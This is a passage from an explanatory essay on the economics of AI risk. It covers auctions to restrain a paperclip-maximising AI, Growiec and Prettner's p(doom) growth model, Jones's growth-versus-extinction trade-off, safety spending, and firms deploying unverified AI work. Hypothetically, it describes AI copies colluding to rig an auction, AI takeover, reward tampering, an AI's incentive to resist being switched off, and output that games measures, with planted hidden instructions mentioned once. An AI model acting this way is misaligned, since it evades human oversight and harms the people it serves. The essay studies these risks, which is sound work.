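which is exactly the harm that the participant's presence does to the others. If three people bid 10, 7 and 4 dollars for a painting, the first wins and pays 7, because without that bidder the painting would have gone to someone who valued it at 7.

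Suppose a paperclip AI wants to build up to five plants near a town. The table shows what each plant is worth to the AI and how much it harms the town.

| Plant | Value to the AI | Harm to the town |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 10 |
| Second | 50 | 20 |
| Third | 40 | 30 |
| Fourth | 30 | 40 |
| Fifth | 20 | 50 |

The total is highest with three plants. They are worth 150 to the AI, which pays 60 for the harm they do. The AI has no reason to exaggerate how much it values the plants, since getting a fourth approved would add 40 to its payment for a plant worth only 30 to it.

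Ng and colleagues expect paperclip production to stop because the AI's reward from each additional paperclip falls, while other agents have more to gain from stopping production as it increasingly threatens their welfare. At some point, these agents' combined stake exceeds the AI's. This assumes that the AI cannot tamper with its own reward and that the participants are roughly equal in power.

The first of those reasons does not apply to Bostrom's machine, which values every paperclip equally. It would build all five plants if each were worth 60 to it. Yudkowsky suspects that even an AI with a hundred goals would have at least one that it could always satisfy a little better by using more energy. Rising harm could still stop such a machine, but only if people could outbid it.

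People need money to prevent harm this way. Preventing the fourth and fifth plants reduces the AI's gains by 50, so under the standard rule the town pays 50, and it still suffers 60 in harm from the other three. The town's payment and the AI's both go to whoever runs the auction. Ng and colleagues note that the mechanism guarantees that nobody loses by taking part if every outcome is worth at least zero to everyone. A town next to a paperclip plant does not meet that condition. The organiser could compensate the town, but if the amount depended on the harm the town reported, the town would have a reason to exaggerate.

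People might value their lives above any number of paperclips, but they can't pay more than they have. An AI with 90 per cent of all income could outbid them, as it did in the energy market. The auction therefore protects people only if the AI's budget is limited or someone else pays for them.

Copies of the AI could also cheat by colluding. Suppose two copies each report that five plants are worth 1,000 to them. Removing either copy would not change the outcome, so neither pays anything, and the town suffers the full harm of 150. Ng and colleagues found a milder form of collusion in a simulation in which two learning programs ran oil refineries and bid for 15,000 pollution permits a day. When the researchers rewarded each program for its own refinery's profit, permits sold for about 100 dollars. When the researchers rewarded both for joint profit, the programs learned to push the price to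 zero without communicating.

Collusion in the simulation did not increase pollution, because the number of permits was fixed. Each permit allowed one ton of greenhouse gas, so the refineries could emit 15,000 tons a day, compared with about 300,000 if they paid nothing and had no cap. In the example with the plants, by contrast, the bids determine how much harm the auction allows. A fixed cap is safer when bidders might collude, though someone has to set it.

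The AI also has to take part. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could make an AGI pay unless it operated on a platform designed to enforce the payments. They also acknowledge that a single superintelligence whose welfare outweighed everyone else's would stop making paperclips only when it wanted to. A power grid operator could cut off an AI that refused to pay, as long as the AI needed the grid. An AI that could kill everyone before trading began, like the one in the exchange model, would have no reason to bid.

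## A growth model in which the machine maximises the wrong good

Taxes, caps and auctions can restrain an AI only while people can enforce them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models an economy in which people have already lost that power and an AI runs everything. What happens to people then depends on which good the AI is trying to maximise. The term "p(doom)" is AI researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Growiec and Prettner also ask how much of this risk would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth, a question the economist Charles Jones raised in 2023.

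### Hardware, software and full automation

Growiec and Prettner divide the inputs to production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, the information that directs those actions:

Y = F(X, S), with X = F₁(K, L) and S = F₂(H, Ψ).

Output Y depends on hardware X and software S. Hardware consists of capital K (machines, robots and computers) and human physical labour L. Software consists of human thinking H and computer programs Ψ. Hardware and software are complements because each is useless without the other, like an oven and a recipe. Within each category, though, machines may be able to replace people.

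Suppose output equals hardware or software, whichever is smaller, and each machine supplies one unit of hardware. If only people can supply software and they supply 100 units, then 200 machines produce no more than 100 machines do, because human thinking limits output to 100 units. Now suppose each machine comes with a computer that can do all the thinking needed to run it. Then 200 machines produce 200 units and 400 machines produce 400, however many people there are.

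Once the bottleneck is gone, output grows as fast as machines can build more machines. Suppose it takes one unit of output to build a machine, each machine produces one unit a year, and 5 per cent of machines wear out annually. If the economy reinvests 35 per cent of its output, the number of machines and output both grow by 30 per cent a year. Growiec and Prettner consider growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year plausible after full automation, because computing capacity has historically grown at about that rate. Without an AI takeover, they expect growth of about 1.75 per cent a year. They assume the supply of energy keeps up with the machines.

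### One problem, two goods

An AI that cared only about people's welfare would divide output between consumption and new machines so as to

maximise ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C) dt, subject to K̇ = Y − C − δK.

Here C is human consumption, u(C) is the utility people get from it, and ρ is the discount rate, which gives less weight to utility further in the future. The constraint states that the yearly change in capital, K̇, is whatever output remains after consumption and wear and tear, δK. Growiec and Prettner write the paperclip AI's problem as

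maximise ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C†) dt, subject to K̇ = Y − C† − δK,

where C† stands for paperclips. The two problems are mathematically identical apart from the label on the good, so they have the same solution. Both AIs reinvest the same share of output and produce the same growth. In the example, an output of 100 becomes 1,379 after ten years.

| After ten years | AI that maximises human consumption | Paperclip AI |
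|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,379 | 1,379 |
| Reinvested in machines | 483 | 483 |
| Human consumption | 896 | 0 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 896 |

National accounts that valued paperclips at their cost would record the same boom whether the machine had the right objective or the wrong one, so rapid growth is no evidence that its objective is right.

The match is exact only if the paperclip AI values each extra paperclip less than the last, as people do with consumption. Bostrom's AI values every paperclip equally. In this economy, it could turn a unit of output into paperclips now, or use it to build a machine and have almost two units next year. It would face the same choice next year and again prefer to wait, so it would never make a paperclip, and the maximisation problem would have no solution. A real AI would eventually run short of energy or metal and have to start making paperclips, but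 the model has no such limit.

Growiec and Prettner assume, rather than derive, that misalignment kills people, by setting the probability of human survival to zero from the moment the paperclip AI takes over. Nobody in the model resists, stores food or offers the AI anything in trade, and the AI controls everything from the start, so it never has to spend effort seizing resources. They attribute the deaths to the AI taking the energy and materials people need, which fits poorly with their assumption that energy never limits growth. In the equations, people get nothing because any output they consumed could have become paperclips or another machine.

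A slight concern for people would change this result, though perhaps too late. If the AI's utility is the logarithm of paperclips plus a thousandth of the logarithm of human consumption, it gives people about a thousandth of everything it doesn't reinvest. With growth of 30 per cent a year, human consumption would return to its starting level after about 26 years and reach roughly 500 times that level after 50, but people would have starved in the first year.

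### Other ways to get the objective wrong

The paperclip AI is the first of five failure modes in the paper. In another, the AI maximises only some of the goods people need, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and its objective might omit fresh water or oxygen. People may be safe until the AI discovers how to produce the goods in its objective without the omitted one.

The objective could also include too much. If an AI counts a lethal good as part of human consumption, it will produce that good. Examples might be bacteria that are useful for making energy but deadly to people, or a new drug that causes bliss and addiction.

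An AI with a good objective may still cause harm that builds up slowly. Growiec and Prettner cite pollution, weapons and people's loss of purpose in an automated world as examples. They assume that the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption, and that an AI whose values became fixed before anyone recognised the danger does nothing to reduce that risk. Extinction is then certain to happen eventually. A corrigible AI, one that lets its objective be corrected as people learn more, would start spending on safety.

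Finally, the AI might stop working, for example because it finds a way to give itself unlimited reward without doing anything. People who depended on machines that only the AI understood would then have to rebuild the economy with whatever skills they still had.

Even an AI that cares about people needs a rule for combining their interests. Suppose it has 100 units of consumption to share equally, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their share. Total utility is highest with about 37 people, who get 2.7 units each, while average utility is highest with one person, who gets all 100. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI maximising the average might keep the population small by any means from birth control to killing.

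### The probability of doom

To organise these possibilities, Growiec and Prettner use a tree with four branching points. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability *p*₁. If it arrives, it takes over decision-making with probability *p*₂. If it takes over, it is misaligned with probability *p*₃. If it starts out aligned, it is not corrigible with probability *p*₄, and disaster comes later. Adding the two paths to disaster gives

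p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are 0.5, p(doom) is 18.75 per cent, with immediate misalignment contributing 12.5 percentage points and later failure 6.25. There is a 75 per cent chance that AI never takes over, and a 6.25 per cent chance of what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, in which an aligned AI makes people enormously rich.

Many combinations of the four probabilities produce a similar p(doom). The table shows three of the paper's scenarios, with the chance of cornucopia calculated from the same numbers.

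| Scenario | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | p(doom) | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

Growiec and Prettner pair these scenarios with overall estimates by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Those estimates are real, but Growiec and Prettner chose the four component probabilities themselves, as illustrations that produce similar totals. They warn readers not to attribute the component probabilities to the people named, and know of no survey that has asked experts for them.

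The tree has no branch in which a misaligned AI takes over and people still do tolerably well. Doom includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the tree can cover Thompson's AI, which taxes people instead of killing them. The welfare calculations leave out that case because they count every immediate misalignment as death.

### What faster growth is worth

Given so much uncertainty, Growiec and Prettner ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept, rather than predicting p(doom). Jones first worked through this trade-off for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

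In Jones's simplest model, each year of using an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up". The planner decides how many years to run the AI, and afterwards consumption stays constant. Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk (not wear and tear, as before), and *v* the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI brings a gain of *g* and an expected loss of δ*v*, so the planner stops when

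*v* = *g*/δ.

With these numbers, the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. Regulators' estimates imply that a year of life is worth around 250,000 dollars, and average consumption is about 40,000 dollars, so Americans' current *v* is about 6. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

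| | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of using the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Final consumption, compared with today | 55 times | 1.57 times |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% |

With risk aversion of 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount and utility has no upper limit. With *c* measured relative to today's consumption, *v* is 6 + ln *c*, so consumption must rise 55-fold to bring *v* from 6 to 10. With risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never reach 7. Because of this bound, even infinite consumption would raise utility by only a sixth, and a planner would not accept more than a one-in-seven chance of immediate extinction to get it.

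The answer is just as sensitive to the risk itself. If each year of AI carries a 2 per cent risk, *g*/δ is 5. This is below today's *v*, so the planner never starts, whether risk aversion is 1 or 2.

Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. With risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a *v* of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for the same growth. Someone with twice the average has a *v* of 13 and would refuse anything above about 0.8 per cent. A model with a single planner for all humanity does not show this disagreement.

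Jones finds one large exception to the result that bounded utility makes people cautious about AI risk. AI might cure diseases, and longer life doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra consumption does. Suppose people expect to live another 40 years and AI would raise that to 80. If they cared only about their own expected years of life, they would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate extinction, even if AI did nothing for their incomes.

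The simple model also overstates the benefits of AI by assuming that consumption would not grow without it. An online extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, allows for growth from other sources and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

### Growiec and Prettner's thresholds

Growiec and Prettner include such growth, at 1.75 per cent a year, and compare it with growth of 5 to 40 per cent after an AI takeover. They calculate the highest acceptable probability that the AI is misaligned and immediately kills everyone. They also calculate how late extinction would have to come, if it were certain, for takeover to be worthwhile. The table gives both results for growth of 30 per cent.

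| Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion 1 | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion 1.5 | Earliest acceptable extinction, risk aversion 1 | Earliest acceptable extinction, risk aversion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 267 years | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 85 years | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 42 years | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 30 years | 118 years |

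Their preferred case is risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, which gives a limit of 0.28 per cent. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028 per cent.) With risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to about 0.001 per cent. With risk aversion of 0.7, the benefits of growth are infinite at this discount rate, so the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. That result is better treated as a failure of the calculation than as a recommendation.

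A patient planner with logarithmic utility accepts a higher immediate risk, because the reward is centuries of rising consumption, but insists that certain extinction come later, because the people it would deprive of life count for more. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss 20 years away counts for 55 per cent as much as the same loss today, and a loss 196 years away counts for 0.28 per cent. The 0.28 per cent figure matches the highest acceptable risk because both calculations measure how much future life the planner will give up for extra consumption, and extra consumption hardly matters with risk aversion of 1.5.

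People who reject discounting would not accept extinction at any date in exchange for growth. Even for those who accept it, discounting does little to justify ignoring a near-term risk. In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (2024), Growiec expected transformative AI within one to four decades and concluded that reducing the risk should be a priority even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

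The preferred limit of 0.28 per cent depends heavily on Growiec and Prettner's assumption that utility is zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which a person dies. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With risk aversion of 1.5, people would already enjoy 99.5 per cent of the most utility that consumption could give them, so growth could add almost nothing. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or 17 million dollars at the consumption level Jones uses. The next table shows the limits recalculated with Jones's value of six years of consumption for a year of life, keeping the discount rate at 3 per cent and growth at 30 per cent.

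| Risk aversion | Limit in the paper | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Bounded utility still makes the planner more cautious, but the planner no longer refuses nearly all risk. A planner with risk aversion of 1.5 would reject a 20 per cent chance of extinction but accept a 10 per cent chance.

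The assumption that misalignment means death matters at least as much. Suppose a misaligned AI instead behaved like Thompson's tax collector and left people with a quarter of the consumption they would have had without it. With risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept a misalignment probability of up to about 44 per cent, whichever value of life is used. People might reasonably refuse that gamble, because consumption doesn't measure the loss of living under a ruler they can't remove.

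Growiec and Prettner also consider later disasters. If the chance of immediate extinction is 0.003 per cent, the planner accepts up to a 1.2 per cent chance that an AI that cannot be corrected causes extinction after 50 years. If the yearly risk instead rises steadily with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with risk aversion of 1.5 almost never accepts the takeover.

### How much to spend on safety

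If people are going to build transformative AI anyway, the planner can only choose how much to pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate this for logarithmic utility, which they regard as the conservative case. To remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever. This would cut consumption to an eighth of its initial level, but the economy in the model grows by 30 per cent a year, so consumption would recover within about seven years.

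They compare such figures with actual spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, which one estimate put at around 50 million dollars in 2020, and conclude that the world invests far too little in safety. The data are old, but the gap is so large that newer data would hardly close it. The greater difficulty is that willingness to pay for a perfect solution does not show what real spending would achieve, because some problems get no easier with more money, however valuable a solution would be.

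*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) includes this missing element. American regulators value a life at around 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's baseline case, people face a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it.

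The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best policy is to spend 8.3 per cent. These calculations include only the lives of people alive today. Giving some weight to a future population as large as the present one raises the baseline figure from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

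In Jones's model, the case for safety spending depends on both the size of the danger and how much of it safety research can eliminate. By his approximation, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case saves lives worth about three dollars. If research could eliminate only a tenth of the risk, instead of half, that dollar would save lives worth about 60 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

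Economist Judith Chevalier doubts that societies measure the loss from extinction by adding up the value of individual lives, as Jones does. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) estimates that American spending on deflecting asteroids makes sense only if a life is worth about 750,000 dollars over a ten-year horizon, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure. People may care less about extinction than the sum implies, or they may struggle to judge very small probabilities. The low spending could also reflect free-riding, since a country that prevents an asteroid strike protects others that paid nothing. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse with AI, because a country that ignores safety can also profit by moving faster. A 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury similarly attributes underinvestment to benefits that go to other countries and future generations.

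Growiec and Prettner argue that even Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whose estimate of p(doom) is below 0.01 per cent, should support giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption. This argument depends heavily on invented probabilities. They reach 0.01 per cent by assuming that a takeover is very unlikely (*p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.01) but fairly dangerous if it happens (*p*₃ and *p*₄ both 0.01). They then calculate that, with a 3 per cent discount rate and 30 per cent growth, the planner would give up 25 per cent of consumption to remove the danger after a takeover.

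The same p(doom) could come from a takeover that is more likely but much safer. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0.5 and *p*₃ and *p*₄ are both 0.0002, p(doom) is still 0.01 per cent, but the planner would pay only about 0.6 per cent of consumption. The chance of immediate misalignment would be below the 0.28 per cent limit, so the planner would go ahead with the takeover. The planner therefore needs more than an overall estimate of p(doom) to decide what to spend or whether to build the AI.

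### Whether slower growth is safer

In their comparison, Growiec and Prettner assume that people who avoid an AI takeover face no existential risk from AI, and that other dangers, such as nuclear war, add the same amount to the discount rate with or without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stopping technological progress can be dangerous. Suppose the world is in a stage of technology with a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, and safer technology is 50 years away. The chance of getting through is 61 per cent. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous stage would last 25 years and the chance would be 78 per cent. If progress stopped, catastrophe would almost certainly happen eventually. Growth also makes people rich enough to give up some consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential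 risk Kuznets curve". In their 2025 revision, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. Their argument is about speeding up technology in general, so it doesn't support speeding up AI without also speeding up safety research. It is also weaker if the danger comes from developing each new technology, because faster progress doesn't reduce the number of dangerous steps.

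Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this distinction to a company approaching transformative AI. Operating a powerful model carries a risk every month, and each advance towards a stronger one carries a risk of its own. A regulator wants to limit the monthly risk while delaying progress by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Gan's scenario uses the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 per cent if development goes ahead at full speed for 18 months.

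By the end of that development, the monthly risk would be 57 times the permitted limit unless safety research reduced it. Safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times, which would take about 17 months if each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power devoted to safety. The regulator allows 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as this, no policy could satisfy both the limit and the deadline.

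Gan proposes that the company work only on safety at first and then develop its models on the original schedule. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it started a year late, it could repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. One version of the plan is designed for the least productive safety research with which it could still work. It lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. That loss is modest compared with Growiec and Prettner's permanent sacrifice of most consumption. But its size depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

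### Does fast growth require an AI takeover?

In Growiec and Prettner's model, people choose between slow growth under human control and fast growth under an AI's control. They argue that production requires, among other tasks, decisions by managers, politicians and generals. If people keep making these decisions themselves, they hold back the rest of production, just as human thinking did in the example with 200 machines.

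In other growth models, growth does not depend on an AI takeover. Trammell and Korinek show that once machines can substitute well enough for labour, accumulating machines can sustain growth by itself, without an AI setting the economy's goals. People in these models can still own the machines and decide how much to save.

The disagreement is about whether the number of decisions people must make grows with output. With growth of 30 per cent a year, output multiplies by 190 in 20 years. If people had to approve every project and projects stayed the same size, they would have to make 190 times as many decisions and would soon become a bottleneck. If they only set a budget and a list of forbidden activities each year, the same number of people could oversee a much larger economy. They would know less about what they were approving, but they could still change the machines' instructions. Growiec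 and Prettner count people's voluntary transfer of decisions to AI as a form of takeover. Their claim that a takeover would be irreversible needs a separate argument, which they base on AI's growing advantage in ability and its incentive to resist being switched off.

If fast growth is possible under human control, gambling on a takeover becomes less attractive. Suppose people could have growth of 10 per cent without a takeover and 30 per cent with one. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with a 3 per cent discount rate, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction then falls from 45 to 32 per cent if risk aversion is 1, and from 0.28 to about 0.1 per cent if it is 1.5. They doubt that people would keep control, however, because a firm that waits for human decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide.

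## Why firms would deploy systems they cannot check

A firm may let AI act without human approval even when it faces no pressure from competitors, because approval takes up skilled people's time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the whole economy around the cost of checking machines' work. They argue that AI will produce work much faster than people can verify it, and that firms will often choose to use the unverified work because they keep the savings while other people bear most of the risk.

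### One firm's decision to skip a check

Suppose using AI for a task saves a firm 10, and checking the result costs 4. The result has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fault that will cost the firm 20 and outsiders 200 if nobody catches it. Assume for now that a check catches every fault before it does harm.

| | Firm's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 | 10 − 0.05 × 220 = −1 |
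| Checked | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The firm skips the check because it would cost 4 and save the firm an expected loss of only 1. The same check would save society an expected loss of 11. Society would be better off without the AI than with it unchecked.

This result holds only if the outsiders have no dealings with the firm. If the loss of 200 fell on customers who knew the risk, they would pay 10 less for unchecked work, and the firm would do better to check, provided it could prove that it had. High checking costs can therefore stop firms from using AI instead of leading them to use it unchecked. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a similar prediction about organisations that have to defend their decisions. AI agents make it cheaper for them to combine services from many suppliers, but the saving gives them less reason to do so when the results are expensive to verify.

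Employees may also skip checks that their employer would want. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to AI, chooses how carefully to check the result, and has to redo the task after finding an error. Suppose the task takes 60 minutes by hand, the AI takes 5 minutes and makes an error one time in ten, and a thorough check takes 15 minutes. Checking, and redoing the task by hand when there is an error, adds an average of 21 minutes. If the worker considers an undetected error as bad as losing 200 minutes, the expected loss from not checking is 20 minutes, so the worker skips the check. If the error is as bad as losing 220 minutes, the expected loss is 22 minutes, so the worker checks thoroughly. The paper finds that such abrupt switches are a general feature of delegation when checking takes time or effort.

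### The cost of automating and the cost of verifying

In the core model of Catalini and colleagues, tasks run from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task *i* is

c_A(i) = i/K,

where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to train machines. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H(i) = w × t(i)/S,

where *w* is the wage, *t*(*i*) is the time before an error would reveal itself, and *S* is people's accumulated experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors within milliseconds, whereas a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often recognise a mistake before its consequences appear.

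Firms automate a task if the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage. They can afford to verify the work if the cost of checking it, c_H, is below *B*, the most they would pay for a check. In the earlier example, *B* is 1 and c_H is 4, so the firm cannot afford the check. The two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
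| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Let m_A be the share of tasks that are cheap to automate, m_H the share that are affordable to verify, and s_v (the "verifiable share") the share that are both. The "measurability gap" is m_A − m_H. The next table shows these shares when the wage is 1, the budget is 0.4, and errors in harder tasks take longer to appear, with *t*(*i*) = *i*.

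| *K* | *S* | Cheap to automate (m_A) | Affordable to verify (m_H) | Both (s_v) | Runaway Risk Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The first three rows illustrate Proposition 1 of the paper. More computing eventually makes every task cheap to automate, but does nothing to make verification affordable. In the last row, people have lost half their experience. Proposition 2 explains how automation could cause that loss. Experience settles at

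S = (T_m + T_sim)/d,

where T_m is the share of time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the share they spend on simulated practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. With *d* = 0.1, T_m = 0.08 and T_sim = 0.02, experience is 1. If AI takes over routine work and T_m falls to 0.03, experience falls to 0.5 unless simulated practice rises to 0.07.

Beginners no longer do the work that would have made them experts, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". They cite a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers. Experts who correct an AI's mistakes also produce the data used to train it to replace them.

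The paper is inconsistent about how experience affects the cost of a check. In an extension, experts' wages rise faster with experience than their speed does. An expert with four times the experience might work four times as fast but charge eight times as much per hour, so each check would cost twice as much. On that assumption, a loss of experience would make checks cheaper, which contradicts Proposition 2.

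### How unverified work displaces useful work

Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI drifts away from what people want when they cannot check it. Proposition 3 states that alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at

τ = T/(T + η × gap),

where *T* is the share of time people spend steering and verifying AI, η is how quickly unsupervised systems drift, and a negative gap counts as zero. If *T* = 0.1 and η = 0.5, alignment is 0.5 when the gap is 0.2 and falls to 0.25 when the gap is 0.6. People would have to triple the time they spend on oversight to bring it back to 0.5.

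The paper gives too little support for this equation. A finished program does not change its behaviour because nobody is monitoring it, so the assumption fits systems that developers keep retraining on measured results much better than systems they leave unchanged. The gap is also a poor measure of danger. If 40 per cent of tasks are cheap to automate and 50 per cent are affordable to verify, but only 20 per cent are both, the gap is negative and the equation predicts no drift. Yet firms would still automate 20 per cent of all tasks without verifying them. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks are the real source of risk, but keep the gap in the equation.

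The harm from unverified work is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L,

where *L* is the total amount of AI labour. Catalini and colleagues call *X* the "Trojan Horse" externality. It represents work that does well on every available measure but fails to provide what people wanted, as Goodhart's law would predict. One of their examples is a teaching program that keeps students satisfied by giving them answers, so that they learn less. Such work uses up real resources, which are then unavailable for consumption or investment.

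Suppose the economy produces 100 units with 100 units of AI labour, s_v is 0.4 and τ is 0.5. *X* is then 30, which leaves 70 for people to consume or invest. Suppose also that output rises only with the cube root of AI labour, because human oversight and other inputs stay the same. Doubling AI labour then raises output to 126 and *X* to 60, leaving 66. Quadrupling it raises output to 159 but leaves only 39. Catalini and colleagues call such an economy a "Hollow Economy" and compare it to the paperclip maximiser. In Growiec and Prettner's model, paperclips displace consumption after one AI has taken control, whereas here the displacement results from many separate decisions by firms that still own their machines.

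The equations probably overstate the loss, because they count unchecked work as adding nothing to output even when it is sound, as it is 95 per cent of the time in the single-firm example. The model is most convincing where faults are rare but very harmful, because a firm can then go for years without a reason to start checking.

### Liability, insurance and audits

The most direct remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they cause. Proposition 4 shows that a larger verification budget can only increase the verifiable share, and liability gives firms a reason to budget more. If the firm in the example were liable for all the harm to outsiders, it would pay up to 11 for a check. Partial liability could also be enough. Because the firm gains 3 by skipping the check, it would start checking once it was liable for more than 30 per cent of the harm (60 of the 200).

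However, a firm can't pay more than it owns, so skipping the check is more profitable than checking for any firm with less than 80 to lose. A start-up with assets of 50 would expect to gain 7.5 without the check and 6 with it, however large its legal liability.

Catalini and colleagues therefore suggest compulsory insurance or capital requirements. An insurer that covered the harm to outsiders would have to charge at least 10 for unchecked work and almost nothing for checked work, so the firm would check. If the insurer could not tell whether work had been checked, a fully insured firm would skip the check. The insurer would then have to charge everyone 10, which would make using the AI unprofitable, and society would lose the gain of 6 from checked work.

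Leaving part of the loss with the firm restores its incentive to check. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares several insurance contracts of this kind for AI agents. When customers bear 20 per cent of each loss, the insurer's claims fall by 20 per cent. A 2,000-dollar deductible with a 500,000-dollar cap cuts claims by 53 per cent, and both contracts reduce adoption only slightly. A 20 per cent share would be too small for the firm in the example, which must bear more than 30 per cent of the loss to have an incentive to check. A cap also leaves the largest losses uninsured.

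Insurers also need to know what caused a loss, which is difficult if someone has planted hidden instructions in text that the AI reads, or if a person and an AI made the decision together. Total claims can also exceed what insurers could pay. One scenario in the paper has 10 million customers and $50 billion in expected claims. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic risks of near-AGI systems. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to sue or compensate.

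Audits avoid some of these problems because they can penalise a firm before anything goes wrong. If auditors inspected one task in ten, a fine of just over 30 for each unchecked task they found would, on average, outweigh the firm's gain of 3. Even the start-up with assets of 50 could pay that fine. But auditors would have to tell a thorough check from a cursory one.

Regulators could also cap the amount of AI labour that firms deploy. Catalini and colleagues would set the cap at the level where *X* reaches an acceptable maximum. If that maximum is 10, with s_v at 0.4 and τ at 0.5, the cap is about 33 units. Raising s_v to 0.7 would double the cap, so firms that wanted to expand would have a reason to improve their checks. Setting the cap requires measuring alignment, though, and the premise of the model is that people often cannot observe it.

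### Whether AI will make checking cheap

If a complete check cost less than 1, the firm in the example would check even without liability. AI might make checks that cheap. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use work they don't understand if they can easily verify the result.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of AI output that people can rely on without trusting the AI that wrote it. AI systems can now write long proofs for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and stated axioms.

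People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a firm asks for a sorting program and a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the request, so the firm would also have to require that the output contain every item from the input. A short list of requirements is enough for a sorting program, but nobody can write a complete list for a program that decides who gets a loan.

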